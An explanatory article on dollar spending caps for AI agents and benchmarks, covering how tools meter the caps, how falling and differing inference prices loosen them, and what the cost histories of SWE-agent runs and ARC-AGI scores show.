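# Dollar caps on AI tasks when inference prices fall and differ

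## What a dollar cap on an AI task limits

A dollar cap limits how many US dollars an AI system may spend on inference, which means running a trained model to get output, in one task. Companies that sell access to models charge for inference by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Software developers set dollar caps so that a program left running overnight does not run up a large bill, and people who test AI systems set them to give every system the same allowance. The second use is problematic because a fixed sum does not buy a fixed amount of capability. The price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply, and the same model can cost different amounts depending on who runs it, when, and under what contract.

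Providers normally list one price per million input tokens (the text a model reads) and a higher price per million output tokens (the text it writes). Many current models write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bills that reasoning at the output rate. A blended price is a weighted average of the two rates, commonly with three parts input to one part output. At that ratio, a model that costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens has a blended price of $4 per million tokens.

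Most dollar caps apply to agents. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly within one task, lets it use tools such as a web search or a command line, and feeds the results back until the job is done. The model keeps no memory between calls, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends the full conversation with every request. If the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens a call, ten calls send 110,000 input tokens in total, and twenty calls send 420,000. Providers reduce the cost with caching, a discount on recently processed text, but cached tokens still cost something. Later steps therefore tend to cost more than early ones, and doubling an agent's budget buys less than double the steps.

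### How software meters the cap

To enforce a dollar cap, software counts the tokens in each call, multiplies them by the prices in a table, adds the result to a running total and stops the run when the total reaches the cap. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026), a tutorial for developers, gives an example with made-up prices, in which a customer-support ticket has a budget of two cents. Before each call, the program sets aside the most it could cost: 1,200 input tokens at the highest input rate of $8 per million, plus 250 output tokens at $20 per million, or $0.0146. The first call costs one cent because some of the input qualifies for lower rates and the reply is shorter than its limit. A second call could cost $0.0146, but only one cent remains, so the program stops without making it.

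Most tools skip the reservation and check the total between calls, so the last call can run past the cap. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, works this way. *Setting Limits*, a chapter of the Inspect manual, gives the example of a $2.00 cap per sample, meaning one item in a test. Inspect compares spending with the cap each time the agent calls the model. At the cap, it ends the run early and scores whatever the agent has produced, which nearly always counts as incorrect. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar setting, and Anthropic advises users to leave headroom because spending can pass the cap.

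All of this depends on the price table, which Inspect users supply themselves, listing each model's prices for input, output, cache writes and cache reads. If a provider halves its prices and the user doesn't update the table, Inspect keeps calculating costs at the old rates and stops the run when the real bill is half the cap. Claude's developer kit has the same weakness by default, because its price table dates from when Anthropic built the installed version. Anthropic warns that the resulting figures can differ from the bill when prices change or when the kit doesn't recognise a model. However, an outdated table keeps the number of tokens allowed under the cap constant as the true price falls, so someone who cared about how much work the system does, and not about the bill, might prefer it.

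A missing price can do more damage than an outdated one, because a model priced at $0 never reaches a dollar cap, and the newest models are the first to be affected. Inspect won't run with a cost limit unless every model in the evaluation has a price. (If the provider answers with a different model that has no price, Inspect applies the requested model's rates and prints a warning.) Other tools let the run go ahead. According to *Budget*, the manual page for spending limits in Docker's agent software, a model without pricing data adds nothing to the dollar total, although the user sees a warning. LiteLLM, an open-source program that routes requests to many providers and tracks spending, downloads its price table from the web. If the download fails, it uses a copy frozen at release, and according to LiteLLM, requests to newer models are then recorded at $0. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* describes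 about 20 minutes in which a broken table caused this for users of older versions, while all their calls still went through.

The platform can also meter spending itself. Anthropic does this with *Session budgets*, a feature for agents that run on its own servers. It prices each model at its public list rate and rejects a budget for any model that has none. The total includes web searches at $10 per thousand and running time at $0.08 an hour, and it ignores any discount the customer has negotiated. OpenAI's controller leaves out charges for hosted tools, so a $5 cap allows slightly different spending under the two systems, even before any prices change.

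### Controlling the bill and limiting the system

The makers of these products mostly intend the cap to limit the user's bill. *Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial (Avilla, 2026), gives the example of an unattended coding agent that retries an unreliable test until morning. Falling prices don't make a cap worse at limiting the bill. A $5 cap still prevents a $50 bill, and the user gets more for the money.

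A dollar cap can also limit what the system does, including how many approaches it tries, how long it searches, and how hard a problem it can finish. When inference prices fall, the same cap lets the system do more, so the original limit no longer applies.

Avilla's demonstration happens to show a cap doing both jobs. Avilla put a ten-cent cap on an agent and asked it for a brief on a software market. The agent made 11 tool calls, reached 12 cents and paused with nothing written. With the cap raised to $5, it picked up where it had stopped and finished the brief at a total of $1.83. For this one run, then, ten cents prevented the task altogether, while $5 was only a guard against waste. (Ten of the first 11 calls were web searches. At the rate in Anthropic's documentation those alone would come to ten cents, although Avilla describes the cap as covering token costs only.)

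Evaluators sometimes cap spending deliberately to limit how well a model performs. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, cites a UK AISI case in which testers limited each run to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that the testers could not calculate a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The limit was in tokens, not dollars, but it shows that a spending cap can hold results well below what a system could otherwise achieve.

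### The score curve

How much a cap restrains a system depends on what the system would have achieved by spending more. In a July 2026 note on metrics of agent capability, METR defined a function that helps describe this. The function, s(x), is the score an agent reaches on a task when it spends x, where x may be money, tokens or time. Its graph is the score curve.

Most benchmarks report only one point on the curve of score against spending. METR considers that adequate when the curve levels off early, since any reasonable budget then gives about the same score. It is much less adequate when scores keep climbing. METR cites AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding contests. Its accuracy rose from close to 0% on the first attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million, so a budget for AlphaCode is hard to interpret without knowing how many retries it covers.

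Suppose every price falls by a factor of g while the model stays the same. The agent can now do for x dollars what used to take gx dollars, so its new curve is s(gx), the old one shifted to the left. Under a fixed cap B, its score moves from s(B) to s(gB), as if it had moved right along the old curve. The score rises a good deal where the curve is sloped but stays the same on a plateau, where the cap was not limiting the agent anyway. METR observes that many studies report roughly log-linear curves, on which multiplying spending by a given factor adds a constant number of points. If ten times the spending adds 8 points on some test, a tenfold price fall also adds 8 points under an unchanged cap.

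New models do more than reach the same scores for less money. METR sees some reason to think that they help most at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached for any amount of money. If so, a calculation from prices alone would understate what a capped user gains by switching to a newer model.

It is also hard to estimate a capped score from the curve of a longer run, because an agent that knows it has a small budget may choose a different strategy from the start. METR thinks testers should ideally tell agents their budget, and says nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

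### How fast a fixed cap loosens

The fixed-capability price, p, is the lowest price at which a stated level of performance can be bought at a given date. It applies to a unit of work, such as one solved problem of a given difficulty. Tokens make a poor unit here, because a cheaper model may need more of them to solve the same problem. A cap of B dollars buys

B / p

units of work. If p falls by a factor g each year, then after t years the same cap buys g^t times as much. It doubles in value whenever g^t reaches 2, which takes

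12 ln 2 / ln g

months.

Take a $10 cap and, purely for illustration, a g of 10. The doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 2.303, or 3.6 months.

| Time since the cap was set | What $10 buys, at the original prices | Cap that would buy the original amount |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 | $10 |
| 3.6 months | $20 | $5 |
| 1 year | $100 | $1 |
| 2 years | $1,000 | $0.10 |

The faster inference prices fall, the sooner a fixed dollar cap buys twice as much inference. If g, the factor by which prices fall each year, is 2, this takes 12 months. It takes 7.6 months if g is 3 and 2.1 months if g is 50. Measured rates differ widely between tasks, so no single doubling time applies to all dollar caps.

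If g is 10, a budget that paid for 1,000 retries by a system like AlphaCode would pay for a million after three years, enough to raise accuracy from 15% to 30%. Avilla's market brief cost about 18 times the original ten-cent cap. If every charge fell tenfold a year, ten cents would cover the whole job after about fifteen months. But part of that bill may have been for web searches, and search fees need not fall with token prices. METR similarly notes that x would ideally include every cost of the work, such as the cost of running experiments, as well as inference.

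### Named-model and open-choice caps

The formula assumes that whoever runs the task can switch to the cheapest model that is good enough. Many caps instead apply to a run with one named model, and these caps work quite differently.

The sample price table in Inspect's manual lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. At those prices, a $2 cap pays for 200,000 output tokens on Sonnet and 4 million on Luna, not counting input.

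With the model fixed at Sonnet, the $2 cap is effectively a token limit. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so the task stops when its output tokens plus a fifth of its input tokens reach 200,000. Inspect accepts weighted limits of this kind, and the example in UK AISI's manual counts a tenth of the input. The match is imperfect because Inspect's formula counts cached input in full, while the sample table prices it at a twentieth of the ordinary rate. The cap sets the same token limit as long as Sonnet's list price holds, even if other models become cheaper, and loosens only if Sonnet's price drops.

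Keeping the model fixed takes some care. Claude Code accepts either a model's full name or a short alias such as "sonnet", and an alias for a model family can later point to a newer model in that family. Users can also list fallback models to use when their first choice is overloaded or retired. OpenAI's controller is stricter, requiring a fixed model name and halting the run if the reply comes from a different model.

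An open-choice cap limits only the total amount spent. At the sample prices, a user who switches from Sonnet to Luna gets twenty times as many tokens on the same day, though perhaps with worse results. The user can also switch to each cheaper model as it comes out, which is why what the cap buys grows at the rate g.

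## Dollar limits in agent benchmarks

In 2024 a group at Princeton University released SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair real software, and tested it under a cap of $4 per problem. The problems came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python packages. Each task gives the agent a report of a problem with a package, and the agent solves the task if the package then passes a set of tests. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) explain in *SWE-agent* that they chose the $4 cap because their budget was limited. When a run passed $4, their software ended it and submitted any edits the agent had made.

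Yang and colleagues report that the $4 cap stopped 678 of 2,268 runs (30%) with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, 48 of them with no edits to submit. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, it stopped 1,121 of 2,004 runs (56%). Price is a likely reason for the difference. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists blended prices of $15 per million tokens for GPT-4 Turbo and $30 for Claude 3 Opus, so $4 bought about 267,000 tokens of GPT-4 Turbo and 133,000 of Opus.

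This makes the headline scores harder to compare. SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the problems with GPT-4 Turbo and 10.5% with Opus. But in the runs that the agent itself ended, Opus solved 23% (206 of 882) and GPT-4 Turbo 17% (266 of 1,589). Opus might have scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo with an equal token allowance, but this is uncertain because the runs that finish early are probably the ones with easier problems. Token counts are also not directly comparable between models, as Yang and colleagues point out, because each model splits text into tokens differently.

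Yang and colleagues doubted that a higher cap would have raised the scores much. With either model, only about 3% of the runs that hit the cap solved the problem. Among the other runs, GPT-4 Turbo's successes had a median cost of $1.21 and took 12 steps, while its failures averaged $2.52 and 21 steps. If they were right, SWE-agent's score had already nearly leveled off at the $4 cap.

In the same paper, however, SWE-agent solved 17.9% of a 300-problem subset in an average run and 32.7% at least once across six separate runs. Extending a run might therefore have solved few additional problems, while spending the same money on new attempts could have solved many more, provided there was some way to pick out the right attempt.

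The software around the model also affected what the agent could do with $4. In one variant, the agent saw search results one at a time and tended to look through every match until its budget or context window ran out. This variant solved 12.0% of the 300 problems, fewer than a variant with no special search tool (15.7%).

### The caps on mini-SWE-agent

SWE-agent's successor, mini-SWE-agent, drops the special tools and gives the model only a command line. SWE-bench uses it on its leaderboard to compare language models on equal terms. Mini-SWE-agent can enforce a dollar limit and a step limit, and researchers set these at very different values.

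*CodeClash* (2025), in which coding agents compete in tournaments, capped spending at $1 per round. After each command, the agent could see its spending and its limit. The cap was meant partly to control expenses and partly to discourage the agent from filling its context with whole files, and runs almost never reached it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) set limits of $5 and 120 commands per turn. A run that went over was still scored, using whatever file it had left behind. *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark of work that spans several code repositories, allowed $10 and 300 steps.

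Other papers set no dollar limit. *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks models to rebuild programs from scratch, had none. *SWE-Replay* (2026) kept mini-SWE-agent's default limit of 250 steps for two of its three models but ignored the cost limit, so that "external model pricing" would not affect how far the agents explored. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), though it studied cost, set limits of 250 steps and two hours.

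Step limits avoid the price problem but only loosely limit the amount of work, because one step might read three lines of a file and the next might read thousands. SWE-agent's $4 budget ran out between about turn 30 and turn 40, depending mostly on how much text the commands returned. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared four runs of an agent on each coding problem and found that the most expensive run generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. A dollar cap near the typical cost of a problem will therefore stop some attempts at that problem and let others finish, more or less by chance.

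### Scores then and now

Many newer results are on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 55.4% of them in mini-SWE-agent at an average of 19 cents per problem, less than a twentieth of SWE-agent's old cap. The agent had a limit of 50 tool calls and could see how many it had left. Because the problems were screened, its score isn't strictly comparable with the 12.5% of 2024. According to an August 2025 post on the SWE-bench blog, GPT-5-mini scored about five points below GPT-5, and reproducing the GPT-5-mini results costs $18. That is less than four cents per problem if it covers all 500.

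Other models cost far more than $4 on the same kind of task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran SWE-agent on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified with a range of models. The average costs below are the totals divided by 50.

| Model in SWE-agent | Problems solved | Total cost | Average per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | $1,789.67 | $35.79 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | $259.20 | $5.18 |
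| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | $162.93 | $3.26 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24% | $11.77 | $0.24 |

A $4 cap would have limited any model's total to about $200. It would have made little or no difference to DeepSeek V3 but cut Opus 4.1's spending by almost nine tenths. These figures don't show how many problems Opus 4.1 would still have solved.

Average costs also need careful reading because they can depend on the cap. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that most failures of its own model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, were runs that hit the cost or turn limit. With a higher limit, those runs would cost more on average even if they still failed.

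OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well. An audit of 138 problems that models often failed had found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites earlier work showing that some incorrect patches also pass the tests. The benchmark's cost figures are more reliable than its scores, because an agent spends the same amount whether or not the tests judge its answer correctly.

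### What $3 buys

Take a cap of $3, in the range that researchers set for mini-SWE-agent. At Epoch AI's blended price of $15 per million tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, it buys

3 / 15 × 1,000,000 = 200,000 tokens.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on an archive of scanned financial records, gives the October 2026 list prices of ten models. The table below shows blended prices for three of these models, calculated in the same way.

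| Model | Input / output price per million | Blended price | Tokens for $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | – | $15.00 | 200,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $8.00 | 375,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4.00 | 750,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $1.50 | 2,000,000 |

On this measure, the same cap now buys between about two and ten times as many tokens. The blended price is a poor guide for agents, though, because they use far more input tokens than output tokens, and caching makes much of that input cheap. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, an average attempt by GPT-6.1 Sol cost 62 cents and used 2.8 million input tokens, nearly all cached, and only 6,000 output tokens. At that rate, $3 covers 13.6 million tokens, 18 times the figure in the table. Claude Opus 5.5 used a similar mix and cost $1.56 per attempt, so $3 covers about 4.8 million tokens.

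Two models with the same list prices can also use up a cap at very different rates. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the same prices as Sol for input, output and cached reading, but its attempts cost $2.45 on average, four times as much as Sol's. This is mainly because about 911,000 of its input tokens per attempt were uncached, compared with 4,100 for Sol. At $2 per million, those tokens cost $1.82. A $1 cap would have covered an average attempt with Sol but stopped an average attempt with Argon less than halfway through its spending.

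Newer models also get more done with their tokens. In 2024, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo spent an average of $1.59 on each problem it solved, so a $3 cap more or less limited it to one try. At 19 cents per attempt, Gemini 3 Flash Preview could make about 15 attempts at a SWE-bench Verified problem for $3, with an average success rate of 55% per attempt. Repeated attempts at one problem tend to fail for the same reasons, so the extra attempts help less than they would if each were independent.

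### Limits of $60 and $300

As agents take on longer work, some benchmark designers set much larger budgets. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists approximate budgets of $1 for ML-Bench, $4 for CORE-Bench, $123 for RE-Bench and $466 for PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce whole research papers. In the ResearchGym benchmark, agents try to improve on the methods of published AI papers. One task has limits of $10 for model calls and 12 hours. In the paper's main tests, an agent running on GPT-5 stopped improving after about nine hours, so more time would probably have added little.

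Video2World, from October 2026, limits each episode to $60 and three hours. The agent watches a video of a robot or a person handling objects and writes a simulation in which a robot carries out the same task. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine systems one attempt at each of 222 such reconstructions in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos*, with no fixed number of tool calls or model turns. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 25.5% of them, Claude Opus 5 completed 16.0% and GPT-6 Astra completed 10.7%, while the other six systems stayed below 5%. With human help, the completion rate was 58.8%.

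Sixty dollars is 15 times SWE-agent's $4 cap, but the increase in tokens is much larger because the price per token has fallen. At GPT-6.1 Sol's blended price, $60 buys 15 million tokens, 56 times what $4 bought with GPT-4 Turbo.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 mathematics problems from September 2026, allows $300 or 72 hours per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems within that budget. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved five, using more than $220,000 of compute. One attempt at every problem, at the full $300 each, would cost $20,400, less than a tenth of the reported bill. The score of two out of 68 is therefore Astra's result with up to $300 per problem. The model could evidently do more with more money, as UK AISI has also found in tests with larger budgets.

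### The case for counting dollars

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for using dollars despite their instability as a unit. An agent can often raise its score by trying again, so a leaderboard that ignores cost rewards whoever spends the most. They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, by comparing three elaborate published agents with very simple strategies. One strategy, called warming, asks the model again up to five times if its program fails the example tests, making the output a little more random on each try.

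Warming did about as well as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than warming, and a third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. Another simple strategy, which starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones only after a failure, beat LDB with GPT-3.5 at less than half the cost. None of the papers introducing the three agents reported running cost as a main result.

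Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between researchers, who want to know which changes improve a model, and developers, who want to choose a system for a product. They think it makes sense for researchers to avoid dollar costs, because measurements should not change over time and a company should not get a better result just because it has economies of scale. Developers want to know what a system costs, so it helps them that the figure changes when prices do.

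Measuring cost in units other than dollars can mislead developers. Mistral, a French AI company, promoted its Mixtral 8x22B model with a chart that estimated cost by the number of active parameters, meaning those a model uses to process each token. On that chart, an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B. In June 2024, Mixtral 8x7B cost twice as much as Llama 2 13B on Anyscale, a company that hosted both.

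A dollar cap in a benchmark doesn't clearly belong to either side of this distinction. *CrossSWE* compares five models, which looks like the researchers' question, but it gives each of them $10, so the cheaper models get more tokens. That suits a developer with $10 to spend per task, but not someone asking which model is the better programmer, at least if many runs reach the cap.

### Repricing old runs

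Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to publish the number of input and output tokens along with the dollar cost, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices. They built a simple web page that does this. ARC Prize publishes a cost per task for its puzzles, but a dollar figure alone can't be recalculated this way.

Some comparisons don't need to be recalculated. On HumanEval, GPT-4 accounted for most of the cost of both the elaborate agents and the warming strategy, so LATS remains about 50 times as expensive as warming regardless of GPT-4's price. Recalculation is most useful when agents run on different models whose prices have changed at different rates.

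Since 2024, caching has meant that the method requires separate counts of uncached input, cache reads and cache writes, which *TreasuryQA Bench* lists. If it had published only total input and output for GPT-6.1 Sol, a reader would multiply 2.8 million input tokens by $2 per million, add six cents for output, and get $5.67 for an attempt that cost 62 cents. Accurate counts are not always available. *NatureBench* (2026), which measures coding agents against published scientific results, ran some models through Claude Code and got incomplete records of their output, so it had to estimate the missing tokens at one for every four characters of text.

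Good records let anyone recalculate what a finished run would cost today, but it is harder to work out what a capped run would have achieved at today's prices. If the price of GPT-4 Turbo had halved after the SWE-agent tests, each run that stopped at $4 would correctly be recalculated as a $2 run. But under a $4 cap at the new price, the agent would have had another $2 to spend, and the log doesn't show what it would have done with it. This problem affects 678 of the GPT-4 Turbo runs and more than half of the listed Opus runs.

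An evaluator can estimate the effect of a tighter cap, such as $2, by following each log to the point where spending reached $2 and counting any later success as a failure. *SWE-smith* did this with steps, using a single set of runs with a limit of 75 to work out the score at every lower limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of agents for attacking and defending computer systems, does it with dollars. Its agents did not know their cost budgets, so they had no reason to change strategy as they spent more. In *CodeClash* the agents could see their spending, and a smaller budget might have made them work differently from the first step. Repricing can therefore show the effect of a tighter cap reasonably well, but learning the effect of a looser one requires running the agent again.

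A cap on a running system has to take effect before any of these records exist. It can also end a run permanently, as in Docker's agent software, which offers no option to continue after a budget stop. If the price halves and the cap stays the same, the agent can use twice as many tokens. Publishing the token counts afterwards lets people see that this happened, but it doesn't undo a search that ran twice as long as intended.

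Old token counts can at least help someone choose the next cap. SWE-agent's $4 cap bought about 267,000 GPT-4 Turbo tokens, and the same number costs $1.07 at GPT-6.1 Sol's blended price. Lowering the cap to $1.07 before the run would keep the token allowance roughly where it was in 2024, though Sol can do much more with that many tokens than GPT-4 Turbo could.

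## The falling cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

Coding results from 2024 and 2026 are hard to compare because the agents, problems and caps all changed. ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in a format that dates from 2019, is a simpler case. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, has published scores and costs for many models since late 2024.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find this easy, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, gives human scores of 97% and 98%. Language models scored poorly for years, with GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024.

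ARC Prize tests commercial models on 100 unpublished puzzles. It began requiring a cost beside each score in December 2024, when an OpenAI model got different scores at two levels of spending. On its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page, ARC Prize argues that intelligence includes solving problems with minimal resources. It treats dollars as a first attempt at measuring efficiency and expects the industry to look for a better measure.

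### What o3 cost in December 2024

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six samples (separate attempts) per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

o3 had no price when ARC Prize tested it because OpenAI wasn't selling it yet, and ARC Prize has calculated the cost of those runs in three ways. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the original figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles at the six-sample setting, which is about $17 per puzzle, or $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, which was ten times higher. In December 2025, it switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

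| Price applied to o3 preview | Per million tokens | Per puzzle, 6 samples | Per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| o1-pro, March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| o3-pro, December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The two approximate figures in the last column are calculated from token counts. At 1,024 samples, o3 used about 57 million tokens per puzzle. Gundlach and colleagues, in a study of inference prices, put this setting at about $3,000 per puzzle, which is close to the original price. Data Phoenix, a newsletter, gave $200 for the cheaper setting and $3,400 for the larger one, but these figures are inconsistent. The larger setting used 172 times as much compute, so $200 for the cheaper one implies about $34,000 for the larger. In a similar error, ARC Prize's own page still lists $167 per public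 puzzle at the six-sample setting, which is based on the o1-pro price. At $80 per million tokens, the figure would be $22.

The tokens and scores stayed the same. A $100 cap would have covered the six-sample run at the first or third price but not at the second.

### Scores and costs since then

The table below uses the December 2025 prices for o3. The figures for November 2025 come from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), which marks the cost of Gemini 3 Deep Think as presumed. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 come from ARC Prize's own posts, collected under the title *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the verified result for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

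| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | 48.5% | $0.031 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.493 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | 87.5% | $44.26 (presumed) |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
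| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, cheaper setting | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, costlier setting | 92.5% | $2.33 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | no dollar figure |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | no dollar figure |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports only that Opus 5 had a "slightly higher cost" than earlier leading models. The GPT-6.2 score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores that doesn't include costs.

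Eleven months after o3's cheaper run, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched its score at about a fiftieth of the cost. Deep Think equalled o3's expensive run at roughly a hundredth of the cost, and within a few months Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten that run by ten points for almost 9,000 times less. This last ratio would be about 6,500 if the expensive run were priced at o3's original rate, and about 66,000 at the o1-pro rate.

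Cheaper tokens explain only part of the fall in cost. In its cheaper setting, o3 used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, or 56,000 per sample. At o3-pro's price, 52 cents would pay for 6,500 tokens, roughly an eighth of one sample. Even if OpenAI had cut that price eightfold, 52 cents would have bought only about one sample.

In 2024, ARC Prize paid people about $5 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, which was less than o3 cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $0.52 per puzzle, about a tenth of what people were paid.

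### The same caps at three dates

The next table gives the best score that a cap of $1, $10 or $100 per puzzle would have allowed. It covers general-purpose models and includes a score only if its cost is known or clearly falls under the cap, so the actual best score could be higher than the one listed.

| Cap per puzzle | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 14% | 75% | 98% |
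| $10 | 18% | 75% | 98.5% |
| $100 | 75.7% | 87.5% | 98.5% |

Models with a $1 cap scored low at the end of 2024, but they solved three quarters of the puzzles a year later and nearly all of them by 2026. By November 2025, Grok 4 Fast could score 48.5% with a cap of only four cents. Scores under the $100 cap rose much less because o3 had already done well within it. Models now score about the same on this test with $1 as with $100.

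The entries for $1 and $10 at the end of 2024 are the least certain. ARC Prize had measured Claude 3.5 at 14% and OpenAI's o1-preview at 18%, but it published times instead of costs. Claude took about 18 seconds per puzzle, so each puzzle can only have cost a few cents. o1-preview took about four minutes, so each puzzle is very unlikely to have cost $10 but may have cost more than $1.

o3 itself might have done far better than 18% for $10. Six samples cost $26, so $10 would have paid for two, and ARC Prize published no result for two. In that case the rise under a $10 cap would be smaller than the table suggests. On the other hand, the o3 preview was not on sale, so a customer with $100 per puzzle could not have bought its 75.7% in December 2024 at all.

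Specialised programs also did better than general-purpose models at the time. According to ARC Prize, simple brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier, and a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries scored 81% on a separate private set. Someone who only wanted to solve these puzzles cheaply in 2024 would not have used an off-the-shelf language model.

The entries for the end of 2025 may also be low, because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December, after the forum post. For November 2026, the 98.5% under a $10 cap relies on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and lists their prices, gives a price of $3.75 per million output tokens under a discount that lasts until the end of the year. At that rate, $10 pays for 2.7 million output tokens, far more than one of these puzzles should need, so the model probably fits under a $1 cap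 as well.

These are average costs, so a strict $1 cap could still stop Gemini 3.1 Pro on its most expensive puzzles and bring its score below 98%. ARC Prize's averages don't show how often that would happen.

### Training on similar puzzles

A model can cost less to run on a test because its developers trained it on that kind of test. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so the size of the training's effect is unknown.

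The 2024 model used as the starting point already had this training, so the training can explain the later fall in cost only if developers have since done more of it or done it better. They may well have, since the benchmark became famous and its public puzzles are free to use.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that ARC Prize released in 2025 in the same format, offers a partial check for memorization. Data Phoenix reported an estimated score of 4% on it for o3 at a low setting. Beam 1.0, which the company Reflection released in October 2026, scores slightly lower than o3's cheaper run on ARC-AGI-1, at 74.0%, but reaches 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Newer models have therefore not just memorized the older puzzles. But practice on puzzles in this format would help with both sets, so Beam's better result doesn't rule out a large effect from such training.

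Models with similar ARC-AGI-1 scores can also differ widely on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scores 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, matching o3's expensive run, but 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 89.0% and 61.3%. A buyer who paid for 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at two different dates may therefore not get the same ability each time.

Some of the progress comes from software that developers built for these puzzles. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the company Poetiq reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2 by its own measurement, using GPT-5.2 with changes to its prompts and code. Poetiq said GPT-5.2 had no special training for the puzzles. One observer objected that the approach was specific to ARC-AGI and might not carry over to real work.

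The drop in cost on ARC-AGI-1 therefore shouldn't be used as a general rate of price decline. A $1 cap probably also lets a coding agent do more work than it used to, but we can't tell from these figures how much more.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

Costs seem to have fallen similarly on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per task and a Poetiq system built on Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for $30. Nine months later, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.2%. ARC Prize's list of scores doesn't include its cost, but $2.20 buys about 587,000 of its output tokens, and it averaged 48,000 per task in Artificial Analysis's own tests. So a cap of $2.20 per task would probably have allowed a score of 37.6% at the end of 2025 and 89.2% by September 2026.

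Unlike ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The model has to learn by playing how each game works and what counts as winning. One run now costs tens of thousands of dollars.

| Date | Model and setup | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Cost of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | over $10,000 |
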